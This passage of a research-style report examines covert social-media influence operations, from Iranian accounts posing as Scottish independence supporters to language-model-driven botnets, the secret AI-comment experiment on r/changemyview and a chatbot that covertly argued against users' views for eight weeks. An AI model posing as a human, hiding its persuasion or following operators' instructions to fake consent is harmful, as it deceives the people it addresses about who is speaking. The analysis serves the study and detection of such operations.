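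In eight of the groups, retweets made up at least 95% of all posts. Elmas and colleagues say this may suggest automated or inauthentic activity, but that confirming it would take further analysis. Across the whole dataset, retweets made up 87.8% of posts, so users wrote about one post in eight themselves, compared with at most one in 20 in these groups. Many people retweet at either rate.

The way the team found the groups also favours a high retweet share. Eight of the 11 groups were found because their members retweeted the same accounts, which people who rarely retweet could not have done. The average user also appears in the data only three times, and someone who retweeted one post about the war and never mentioned it again has a retweet share of 100%. Small tweet counts are also a problem for the Brexit botnet, whose accounts averaged fewer than five tweets each about the referendum.

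One group retweeted accounts belonging to the Ahmadiyya, a Muslim community, and another retweeted those of Tanzeem-e-Islami, a Pakistani religious organisation. Members of a third all posted the same sentence calling for restraint, with a link to a petition by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group. Elmas and colleagues consider this activity consistent with open campaigning, although they also suspect that retweet bots may have pushed the petition. Campaigns often give supporters a ready-made tweet to post, which would explain the identical wording without any bots.

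Other groups looked more suspicious to the team. The largest mostly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and was the main amplifier of disputed claims about an explosion at a Gaza hospital. Another, with eight members, almost exclusively retweeted DFRAC, an Indian fact-checking organisation, including several posts that falsely accused Al Jazeera of staging footage of dead bodies. The team says it would still need more evidence about the accounts to establish who was behind these groups.

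Elmas and colleagues also measured how much the promoted accounts depended on each group, by dividing the group's retweets of an account by all the retweets that account received. The group's share was 6% for SoftWarNews, an anonymous Indonesian news account, 21% for a women's account linked to the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir, and 29% for DFRAC. Elmas and colleagues write that the groups' favourite accounts generally got little engagement from outsiders, but even DFRAC received 71% of its retweets from outside the group that promoted it. Some of those may have come from coordinated accounts that the strict cut-off missed, and the rest from people who found DFRAC on their own.

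## Iranian accounts posing as Scottish independence supporters

From late 2021, more than 80 X accounts posed as ordinary British people, most of them young women, and argued for Scottish independence. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, concluded that the accounts worked for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the main force protecting the country's regime. By September 2024, the accounts had published about 250,000 posts, which received more than 1 million reposts and 3.2 million likes. They had nearly 250,000 followers in total, though some people probably followed several.

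The two researchers had no list of accounts from the platform this time, so they made their own. To be included, an account had to be created in 2021 or later, post about Scottish independence, have no identifiable real owner and share several images made for the campaign. Its posting times and software also had to match those of at least three other accounts too closely to be chance. These strict rules should exclude most genuine campaigners but probably miss some of the network's accounts.

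Part of the evidence linking the accounts to Iran was their wording. In 2024 they used the odd phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood" shortly after it appeared on a website connected to IUVM Press. The US Justice Department had seized web addresses belonging to IUVM in 2020, saying that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps used them.

### Nurses, football fans and a private jet

One persona was a former nurse hoping for less inequality, and another was a Liverpool supporter with a favourite defender. Most used photographs stolen from real people. The accounts attacked Nigel Farage and the monarchy, blamed Conservative politicians for anti-immigrant riots, and argued that Scotland subsidised England. One post contrasted Prince George's flying lessons with worsening poverty. Many people in Britain hold such opinions, so the accounts, like many of the Russian personas, deceived readers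 mainly about who was expressing them.

The accounts also asked for reposts directly. The text of their most successful post was "Retweet if you agree", and the message was in an image. The post received more than 17,000 reposts, 82,000 likes and a million views. Its message was probably the slogan quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Dozens of pro indy accounts go dark after Israeli strikes*, that the people robbing Britain travel "by private jet not by dinghy". The slogan mocks complaints about migrants who cross the Channel in small boats. It mentions neither Scotland nor Iran, and people could agree with it without supporting independence.

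A request like this makes reposting a way to vote. Some people who would otherwise have liked the post or scrolled past may repost it to be counted, so the request can increase reposts even if no other fake accounts share the post.

### Why the median misleads

Most of the network's posts got little engagement. The totals average about four reposts and 13 likes per post, but a few popular posts can raise an average far above the typical result. If 90 of 100 posts got no reposts, nine got ten each and one got 310, the average would be four, as in the real network, but the median would be zero.

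In August 2024, OpenAI had played down another Iranian campaign because most of its posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments. Linvill and Warren reply that median engagement is the wrong way to judge an influence operation. They are right if the question is how much attention the network got, because in the example the median would still be zero if the most reposted post had received 310,000 reposts.

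Most posts by real people also get little response, so a low median does not show that readers recognized the accounts as fake. To judge how appealing the personas were, researchers would have to compare them with genuine accounts that had similar follower counts and posted about the same subjects.

The network's most successful post supplied under 2% of its reposts, so one lucky post did not distort the total. Reaching a million reposts would have taken nearly 60 posts that successful.

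The same unevenness appeared within single accounts. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* describes a persona created in May 2024, a "proud Scottish lass" whose portrait was probably AI-generated. Some of her posts got a few dozen interactions and others tens of thousands, although she had only about 2,300 followers by August 2025. The most popular posts must have spread well beyond her followers, through reposts, X's recommendations or both.

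Other Iranian operations have had much less success. Tuquero (2026) cites a study of 9.3 million tweets from campaigns between 2008 and 2020, which found that more than 86% of the Arabic tweets received no interactions.

### Britain yes, Gaza no

The network posted mainly about British politics, Scottish independence and, from October 2023, the war in Gaza. Within a few months it was posting about equally often on all three. Posts on British politics and independence received likes roughly in proportion to their number. Posts on Gaza received far fewer, and in some weeks almost none.

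This is Linvill and Warren's best evidence of a real audience. If the operators had supplied most of the likes themselves, they could have given them to the Gaza posts too, and Gaza matters more to Iran than British domestic politics does. People who followed a supposed Scottish nurse for her views on independence might well ignore her posts about the Middle East. But the operators may have chosen to boost only the posts that built up their personas. The Gaza posts also had to compete with an enormous number of others on the same subject.

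The comparison by subject is rough because the researchers sorted posts by searching for strings of letters. The strings for British politics included "tory" and "king", which also occur in "history" and "making". A post whose message was entirely in an image might not count towards any subject. These errors could shift the proportions but are unlikely to explain weeks when the Gaza posts received almost no likes.

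The network did no better when it pushed a story of its own. In November 2023, 35 of its accounts posted at least 238 times about supposed American whistleblowers at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete, who had exposed US help for Israeli war crimes. The story was apparently invented, and despite the repetition, nobody outside the network used its main hashtags. The Danish students' bots had also tried to start new hashtags, but for harmless causes and jokes.

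### Four per cent of the discussion

Linvill and Warren counted just over 520,000 X posts from January to March 2024 that contained "Scotland" or "Scottish" together with "independent" or "independence". The network's posts and reposts made up at least 4% of them, or about 20,800. That was four to five times the share of the Scottish National Party's official account.

A share four to five times smaller than the Iranian accounts' 4% would give the party 4,200 to 5,200 messages, or about 50 a day for three months. The party's account is unlikely to have posted that often using those words, so both figures probably include other people's reposts. If so, the 4% includes both the Iranians' own posts and readers' reposts of them, and some of the messages came from real people.

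The comparison also sets more than 80 accounts against a single party account. The party's politicians, branches and members have their own accounts, so the result does not show that the network was four times as prominent as the party.

Linvill and Warren consider 4% a significant underestimate, because they had probably missed some accounts and because 39% of the network's posts included an image, often with little or no text. Missed accounts would make the true share higher. Missed image posts would do so only if they made up a larger share of the network's posts than of everyone else's, because real campaigners also post images without the search terms, and leaving those out lowers the total too.

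Linvill told UK Defence Journal that the aim was to make support for independence look more widespread than it was. At 4%, one in every 25 of these messages that a reader came across at random would be from the network or a repost of one of its messages. It is unknown whether that changed anyone's impression of public opinion. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2025 that Iranian interference in British politics appeared to have had "a minimal impact", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Iran's strange Scottish obsession*.

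### Who reposted them?

Besides the response by subject, Linvill and Warren point to how engagement grew. Reposts rose slowly through 2022 and 2023 as the network expanded, then jumped in early 2024. A sudden surge of reposts for a new account would have looked more like purchased engagement.

Gradual growth in reposts could come from a growing audience, but it could also come from a network that mostly reposts itself and keeps adding accounts. If 20 accounts each publish one post and repost all the others' posts, they produce 20 × 19 = 380 reposts. Eighty accounts doing the same produce 80 × 79 = 6,320.

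The number of accounts is better evidence, because each account can repost a given post only once. About 80 accounts could have supplied at most 0.5% of the 17,000 reposts of the most successful post, but they could have supplied every repost of a post that received four. Accounts outside the network must therefore have made most of the reposts of the viral posts, while the source of the remaining engagement is less certain.

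Later findings suggest that some amplification came from within the network. UK Defence Journal reported in November 2025 that a related group of accounts amplified one another's posts within seconds. *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation*, by Cyabra, a company that sells disinformation detection, also describes fake accounts retweeting one another and genuine users engaging with them. The MP Graeme Downie said that elected SNP politicians had unwittingly shared some of the material.

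Linvill and Warren attribute significant engagement to "genuine British accounts" but give no breakdown of who reposted. A check could take a sample of viral and ordinary posts and proceed in four steps:

1. List the accounts that reposted each post, and remove the known members of the network.
2. Look for signs of bought engagement among the rest, such as accounts that also promote cryptocurrency scams.
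3. Count how many different people remain, and how many of them regularly post about British life.
4. Compare the times of the reposts to see whether the network's accounts usually came first.

The first three steps would replace "appears to be organic" with an estimate of how many real people took part. The last step would show whether amplification came early enough to have helped, but not whether people would have reposted without it.

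### The accounts fall silent

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The "fiona" account and many similar accounts stopped posting that day and resumed 16 days later. They then posted praise for Iran's resistance to the United States, and within days "fiona" was posting about Scottish independence again.

These dates do not precisely match a national internet blackout, although UK Defence Journal wrote that they did. According to the Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran*, disruption began on 13 June, but the near-total shutdown did not begin until 18 June. Service partly returned on 21 June and seemed fully restored on 25 June. The accounts therefore fell silent five days before the near-total shutdown and returned about four days after it ended.

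Some operators may have lost their connection early, since the Internet Society's *When Networks Stay Up but Services Disappear* found that the shutdown came in phases and affected networks differently. Others may have been given different work or left their offices when the bombing started. Each explanation would still connect the accounts to Iran, but only the first requires an internet shutdown.

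How much a silence shows also depends on how often an account normally posts. One that posts five times a day would usually publish 80 posts in 16 days, so complete silence is very unlikely to be chance. Cyabra, however, attributed just over 3,000 posts in six weeks to its fake accounts. Villegas (2025), in *Iranian bots behind thousands of Scottish independence posts*, puts the number of those accounts at more than 1,300, out of more than 5,000 that the company examined. That is about 2.3 posts each. If those were all their posts and came at random times, the chance that an account would post nothing for 16 days is:

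P(silence) = e^(−2.3 × 16 / 42) = 0.42, or 42%

About four in ten such accounts would have been silent anyway. They may have posted more on other subjects, which would make their silence more significant. But the company's much-repeated finding that 26% of the accounts discussing Scottish independence were fake does not show that Iran ran all of the fake accounts.

The evidence is stronger for the few accounts that UK Defence Journal had watched for months. In November 2025, X began to show which country's app store an account used, and these accounts used Iran's but routed their traffic through the Netherlands. In January 2026, Iran cut itself off from the internet again during domestic unrest, and UK Defence Journal found that the same accounts fell silent within hours. In the preceding days, they had invented emergencies, including the arrest of a BBC presenter who had supposedly resigned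 on air. This second silence is better evidence than the first because the accounts had already been named as suspects, so they could not have been picked out just for going silent.

### Using a shutdown to measure amplification

A silence can help to show who runs an account, but not who retweeted it. It could also serve as a natural experiment to help researchers measure the effect of amplification, because it removes the network from the conversation for reasons unrelated to Scotland.

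If the network regularly reposted some real campaigners and ignored similar ones, researchers could compare how the two groups changed during the silence. Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between people who had answered bots and similar users who had not.

In an invented example, the boosted campaigners' reposts fall from 100 a day to 70, while the others' fall from 100 to 80 because the war dominates the news. The effect is −30 − (−20) = −10, so the network had been adding about ten reposts a day. If its own accounts had made four of those, the other six were induced retweets, meaning they came from people who would not have reposted without the network.

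The estimate would be reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have if, for example, the network favoured campaigners who also posted about Gaza and who turned to the war sooner than others. The researchers would also need a fairly complete list of the network's accounts, or they would mistake reposts lost from undetected network accounts for reposts lost from real people.

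The shutdown could also help with that problem, because an account that often reposted the network and stopped and returned when it did would deserve a closer look, especially if it did so again in January. Neither Cyabra nor UK Defence Journal reports using the shutdown to measure the network's effect on real users.

### From Scotland to Tehran

On 11 March 2026, Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, described a new network of at least 62 accounts, which they also linked to the IRGC. One group wrote in English and claimed to be from Scotland, England or Ireland. The other wrote in Spanish and claimed to be from Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. The Scottish personas supported independence and the Irish ones a united Ireland, while the Spanish-speaking ones attacked US immigration raids.

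People seem to have written the posts. According to The Jerusalem Post, the researchers saw no sign that a language model was used and noticed occasional human errors. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* that one supposedly British account copied another's post and left a Persian character at the start of a hashtag.

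The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within 24 hours, accounts in the network began posting Iranian propaganda about the war. They shared footage of Iranian strikes, mourned the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and posted an AI-generated picture of a ruined American base. Murray and Linvill argue that Iran used every account it had, including those poorly placed to influence Americans or Israelis.

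This time the accounts kept posting through an internet shutdown, which lasted 88 days according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. The government had said on 10 March that it would provide access to people who could "carry our voice further", Tuquero reports. Operators with such access could keep posting, so an account that posts throughout a shutdown may still be run from Iran.

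The new network's audience seems to have been much smaller than the earlier one's. Its X accounts published 59,403 original posts and received "thousands" of reposts. Even 9,000 reposts would be about one for every seven posts, compared with roughly four per post in the earlier network. Murray and Linvill called the accounts' reach relatively limited but warned that it could grow. Kornick (2026), in *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, quotes the larger figure that press coverage favours, a potential audience of millions, which doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. Meta told Kornick that a third of the listed accounts on its platforms were inactive during the war and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers combined.

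Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that real Scottish and Irish people had interacted with the accounts, though she gave no number. The published figures do not separate engagement before and after the accounts changed subject on 28 February, so they do not show whether those people kept responding. If they had come for opinions about Scotland, engagement should have fallen after the change, as it had with the Gaza posts. Bluesky removed the accounts named in the report and X suspended most of the others, so the comparison is now harder to make.

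### Lego-style clips

Iran also won attention in 2026 without posing as anyone else. Its officials posted sarcastic replies and memes about the United States, and Lego-style videos, reportedly made by Iranian teams, went viral. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard* describes this kind of campaign as culturally savvy and "not fundamentally deceptive". Much of the material was obviously AI-generated and deliberately absurd.

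It is not known whether fake accounts boosted the clips. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien mention the clips alongside the false Scottish and Irish personas but do not connect the two. Popularity alone is not evidence of a hidden network, because people share jokes from sources they distrust, and someone who dislikes both governments may still enjoy seeing one mock the other. An American who reposts a clip from an Iranian embassy can see its source, but someone who reposted the "private jet" slogan probably thought it came from a neighbour.

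## Networks whose posts are written by language models

People seem to have written the posts of the newest Iranian personas. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do the same work for very little money and tailor each post to the conversation it joins, but that doesn't give the personas readers.

### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes the first well-documented case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts known as the fox8 botnet. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. Most probably belonged to people discussing ChatGPT, but some kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, including fox8.news. The botnet consists of the accounts that linked to these sites.

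The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency and posted selfies stolen from other websites. About a quarter of their tweets were original posts, and the rest were replies, retweets and quotes. They had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase, and the pattern for retweets was similar.

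Botometer rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. But Yang and Menczer mapped the links within the botnet and did not count how many real people retweeted it, so their study does not show whether anyone liked the posts. The study also covers an unusually careless operator, who could have kept the network out of the search results with a simple filter for the telltale phrase.

### Replies as a route to views

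In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified a larger operation of at least 686 X accounts that posed as American conservatives. The accounts had published more than 130,000 posts since early 2024, mostly supporting Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. By mid-September, these posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes in total. They averaged one repost for every 53 posts, while the Iranian accounts posing as Scots averaged about four reposts per post.

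These totals are so low that even if every repost came from a real person, very few people shared the network's messages.

The accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, so almost nobody would have seen an ordinary post. All of their posts were replies to real users, which meant they could reach some of those users' audiences. For example, if a senator with 500,000 followers posts about the border, people who open the post to read the discussion may see a reply from one of these accounts.

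A typical reply got several dozen views. If the average was 40, the whole network got about 5.2 million views, though one person could account for many of them. The replies would then have received about 0.6 likes per thousand views, compared with about one per thousand for the adverts that the NATO centre's researchers placed from fake accounts.

Replying to strangers is an old tactic, which the Internet Research Agency's personas used mainly when they were new. The 686 accounts only ever replied to strangers, and they did not answer people who replied to them. A language model makes it practical to keep doing this, because each reply has to fit the post above it, and on some days the network published more than 1,000 replies about the presidential race alone.

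### Sports posts and yard signs

Many of the replies were about baseball, hockey, basketball or football. One looked forward to a Rangers game. Linvill and Warren think these posts were meant to make the accounts look authentic to other users, to X or to both. An account that only praises one candidate is easier to recognise as propaganda than one that also posts about sport. The researchers found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's accounts, but X may have missed them for reasons unrelated to the sports posts.

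The political posts mostly gave opinions and rarely contained outright falsehoods. Besides the presidential race, they covered five Senate races, one House race, a World Health Organization pandemic treaty and a North Carolina voter identification law. In two Republican primaries, the accounts attacked one Republican on behalf of another.

Linvill and Warren compare the replies to the election signs that Americans put in their front yards. A yard sign shows passers-by that somebody on the street supports a candidate, and a row of signs suggests that many people do, even though the signs make no real argument. The network seems to have aimed for the same bandwagon effect by making its candidates look popular to people who were reading a thread for some other reason.

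If so, reposts are a poor measure of its success, since people can see the replies without anyone reposting them. A better test would be to show people the same thread with and without the fake replies, then ask how popular they think the candidate is. Linvill and Warren did not run such a test. The candidates the network favoured in the two primaries both lost, but that is also weak evidence, because they might have lost by more without it.

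Mistakes in some replies showed the researchers how the system worked. These replies included the model's comments on its instructions, which told it which side to take, how long a post could be and which subjects to avoid. The comments also showed that the operators had started with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to one with fewer restrictions. Linvill and Warren think that the operation was too elaborate for a lone enthusiast and that its mix of targets did not suggest a foreign government. They consider a domestic campaign possible or even likely.

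### Stolen accounts in the Green Cicada network

An operation can also take over accounts that already have followers. In August 2024 the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) described what it called the Green Cicada network, at least 5,000 X accounts that a language model almost certainly controlled. It judged that the system was still experimental. The accounts reworded real users' divisive posts as new posts and replies, and amplified other divisive posts by engaging with them.

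Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, described a new network that they believe is the same operation returning. They think it very likely originates in China. According to the Australian news site Crikey, the network had 27 accounts posing as Australians, 62 as Americans and 41 as Filipinos. The accounts posted about community events, the outdoors and local politics, and also compared China favourably with Australia.

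The operators had stolen the 27 Australian accounts from real people. They averaged 650 followers, many more than the accounts in the yard-sign network. Crikey reports that some hijacked profiles had between 3,000 and 68,000 followers, but the profile with 68,000 can't be included in the 650 average, because 27 accounts averaging 650 followers have only 17,550 in total.

Despite this head start, the accounts received little engagement, likely because their followers had chosen to follow a different person. Several of the accounts had posted quite different material before June 2025, and some of their followers may have stopped using X or lost interest when the subject changed. Crikey does not report how many reposts the accounts received or who made them, so this finding is less precise than the one for the yard-sign network.

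The operators also made poor use of their audience. One account had mostly posted about Australian politics, LGBTQIA+ rights and life in Ballarat, a city in Victoria. In November 2025 it began sharing posts in Filipino that accused the president of the Philippines of corruption. Even fluent posts on that subject could not interest people who followed the account for news of Ballarat.

### PRISONBREAK and its borrowed audiences

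In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) described a network of more than 50 X accounts posing as Iranians, which they named PRISONBREAK. They concluded that an Israeli government agency or a contractor most likely ran it. Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but they published 99.5% of their posts after the start of 2025. They urged Iranians to overthrow their government, especially during the war of June 2025.

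The evidence of AI in this case concerns videos and images, so we can infer little from it about whether a language model wrote the posts. The case still shows what an operation can do with striking material but no established audience.

The accounts posted in X Communities, which are discussion groups open to people with a shared interest. One, for opponents of the Iranian government, had 6,700 members. Another had 17,600 members who had joined to exchange follows, so many may not have cared about Iran. The accounts also tagged news organisations and reposted one another. At least seven accounts shared the same video of a supposed protest.

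Fittarelli and colleagues judged that the network got limited organic engagement. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, and the network called on people to go there and free the prisoners. Nearly all of these posts got very few views and virtually no response from real users, but one with a professionally edited video got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

That is about 76 likes per thousand views, close to the 82 per thousand that the Iranians' "private jet" post received, so the likes could be genuine, but they could also have been bought. At the average price in the NATO centre's tests, 3,500 fake likes would cost about €9, though X is more expensive than most platforms. Several videos of people supposedly shouting slogans from their balconies got 20,000 to 60,000 views but little engagement. Those views could also have been bought, since views cost even less than likes.

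The researchers found stronger signs of bought engagement around a linked account that openly used an AI-generated presenter. One of its posts had 163 reposts, and they could see which accounts had made 83 of them. Seventy of those 83 accounts appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post. At most 13 of the visible reposts, or 16%, could have come from ordinary users. This was only one post, and the share from ordinary users may have been different among the hidden reposts.

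PRISONBREAK had its greatest success outside these counts, when several international news outlets mistook its fake video of the prison being bombed for real footage and republished it. The outlets had large audiences that trusted them and urgently needed footage, and the network posted the video while the strikes were reportedly still under way.

### A few accounts with large followings

The contractor Two Six Technologies has tried to estimate how often such accounts succeed. Its 2026 report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, covers thousands of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X that the company considers inauthentic. The typical account received one reaction, such as a like or share, for every 3 to 50 posts. The yard-sign network falls within that range, with one like or repost for every 23 posts.

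Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts did much better than the rest, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post. Two Six Technologies says that many of these reactions were real, but that some came from other inauthentic accounts, which relied on this group for material to share. In 2026, 72% of the successful accounts' posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the whole set.

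Original writing may have helped these accounts gain followers. But 20 reactions from 30,000 followers would be fewer than one per thousand, so the large following could explain most of the difference.

The successful accounts may not all be fake. Two Six Technologies identified accounts using machine learning and reports an average precision of 86%, so about 14% of the accounts it flagged were mistakes, which would be 700 out of 5,000 pro-Russian accounts. A popular commentator who sincerely supports Russia would stand out among them, so 15 unusually successful accounts are too few to rely on without checking each one.

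### The Reddit experiment

Model-written comments did much better on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to the author of any reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich, who have remained anonymous, secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the experiment.

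The team randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the "generic" one, the models saw only the post. In the "personalised" one, they also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's earlier posts. In the "community aligned" one, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past. The system then worked in three steps:

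1. It wrote 16 possible replies.
2. Another model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
3. An account posted the winner after a delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

A researcher also reviewed each comment for harmful content. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving a sample of 478.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
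|---|---:|---:|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of comment karma. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is more than five points of karma per comment. The yard-sign network received one like for every 42 posts, which is a far lower rate, although karma and likes are different measures.

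The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable than the one between the three methods, because the team did not randomly assign any posts to receive a human reply. The system also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Each model comment was the best of 16 attempts, while the human figure includes hasty remarks. But the personalised comments also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, people who commented often and had already earned at least 30 deltas.

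Leaving out deleted posts could have raised the rates if people who had changed their minds were more likely to keep their posts up. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the other 583 had produced none, the rate would be 70 / 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the ordinary users' rate.

The models trained to sound like the forum's members wrote the least persuasive comments. This suggests that the other comments did not persuade people by fitting in, though the comparison is imperfect because the three methods used different mixes of models. Knowing the author's personal details made no clear difference.

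According to the draft, no user ever suspected that AI had written the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, counts 34 accounts. Reddit, however, had already removed 21 of them for breaking its terms of service when the researchers gave the forum's moderators a list, and only 13 were still active.

### Objections and the researchers' defence

The moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented to take part and that the forum bans undisclosed AI (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The research team had also begun tailoring arguments to individuals without first consulting the university's ethics commission. According to The Decoder, the models' instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

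Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, argued that the study had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were debating people.

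The researchers replied that forum users ask for arguments against their views, that the team had checked every comment, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The ethics commission agreed that the risks were minimal and the insights important, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

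The commission had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and obey Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that none of its staff or students were working on it at the time. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers made a fuller apology. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they promised not to publish the results and to stop using the data.

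The false identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. A reader who awards a delta to a supposed rape survivor may be responding to the claimed experience more than to the argument. The experiment therefore tested fluent text and invented authority together, a combination that personas in influence operations also use. A delta is also only a public acknowledgement made that day, and nobody checked whether the readers who gave one still held their new view a month later.

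### Good writing needs readers

The biggest difference between the Reddit comments and the yard-sign replies was probably their audience. On r/changemyview, the author of each post had asked for counterarguments and was likely to read them. The people who saw the yard-sign replies had come to read somebody else's post. The number of reposts a message receives depends on both its audience and its appeal:

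Reposts = views × share of views that lead to a repost

Here are the yard-sign network's average reply, again assuming 40 views, and the most successful post by the Iranian accounts posing as Scots:

| | Views | Reposts per 1,000 views | Reposts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average yard-sign reply | 40 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| "Private jet" post | 1,000,000 | 17 | 17,000 |

The yard-sign replies would still have averaged only 0.7 reposts each if viewers had reposted them at the same rate as the "private jet" post. They would have averaged about 500 if they had kept their own repost rate but had a million views each. Both repost rate and views matter, but the gap in views is far larger in this comparison. However, the comparison is between an average and another network's best result, and the two factors are not independent, because X shows a post to more people if it predicts that they will respond.

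An experiment with chatbots gives stronger evidence that placement can matter more than persuasive ability. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports on 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation openly about the subject moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The chatbot could persuade people but rarely had the chance. A persona that replies to strangers has even less control over what they want to talk about.

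An account's history is a limited advantage. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, and PRISONBREAK's had existed for over a year before they became active, but age alone brought neither network many followers. The Green Cicada accounts were old and had followers, but still got little response. A history probably helps most when the new posts suit the account's existing followers.

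Some operators now steal the accounts of people who have influence as well as followers. *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (Arab News, May 2026) reported that a Russian campaign had taken over hundreds of Bluesky accounts, many belonging to American journalists, academics and film-makers, and used them to post against Ukraine. A follower may repost such a message, however well or badly written, because they trust a person they have read for years.

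## Chinese accounts in the American data-centre debate

It is easy for a fake account to win support from readers who already agree with it, but its influence is then hard to measure, because people who hold the same opinion for their own reasons post much the same things. This happened in 2026 in the American debate over data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. Many Americans do not want one nearby, partly because of electricity prices, water use and the loss of farmland.

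### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. According to the statement, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026), 200 of them had posted about AI and energy policy. Their posts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

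X said it was concerned that these accounts "could manipulate a legitimate debate". It did not say that they had done so, or that their claims were false.

The 200 accounts made up 0.1% of the farm. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other accounts were doing. The other 199,800 may have liked and reposted the 200 accounts' posts, which could have made them look very popular, or they may have been doing something unrelated to data centres, such as advertising cryptocurrency.

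### The campaign OpenAI found in June

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had already reported at least some of this in June, describing a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI could see what the operators asked ChatGPT to write and some of the resulting posts. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, mostly asked for English text, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

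Much of their material came from real news. They gave ChatGPT a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. They asked for comic strips about the rising prices and short comments saying that ordinary households would pay for AI. Fake accounts then posted the results on X with links to genuine articles.

OpenAI thinks the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One of the operators' internal reports described a slower plan for Facebook, in which personas would post about daily life, interact with one another to look organic, and buy adverts. On X, however, OpenAI "found no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity".

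The same report covers a second campaign, which posted cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. It was connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI put that campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a ranking of how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

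At least two of the images in X's August announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). The two companies had therefore found at least part of the same campaign, so counting their announcements as separate discoveries would overstate the amount of Chinese activity.

### Ninety posts in January

Darren Linvill, who had studied the Russian and Iranian personas, searched for the posts in a Clemson University archive that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He used an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* summarises his findings,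 which Business Insider first reported.

Few other people would have used the hashtag, which made it useful for the search but a poor way to reach an audience.

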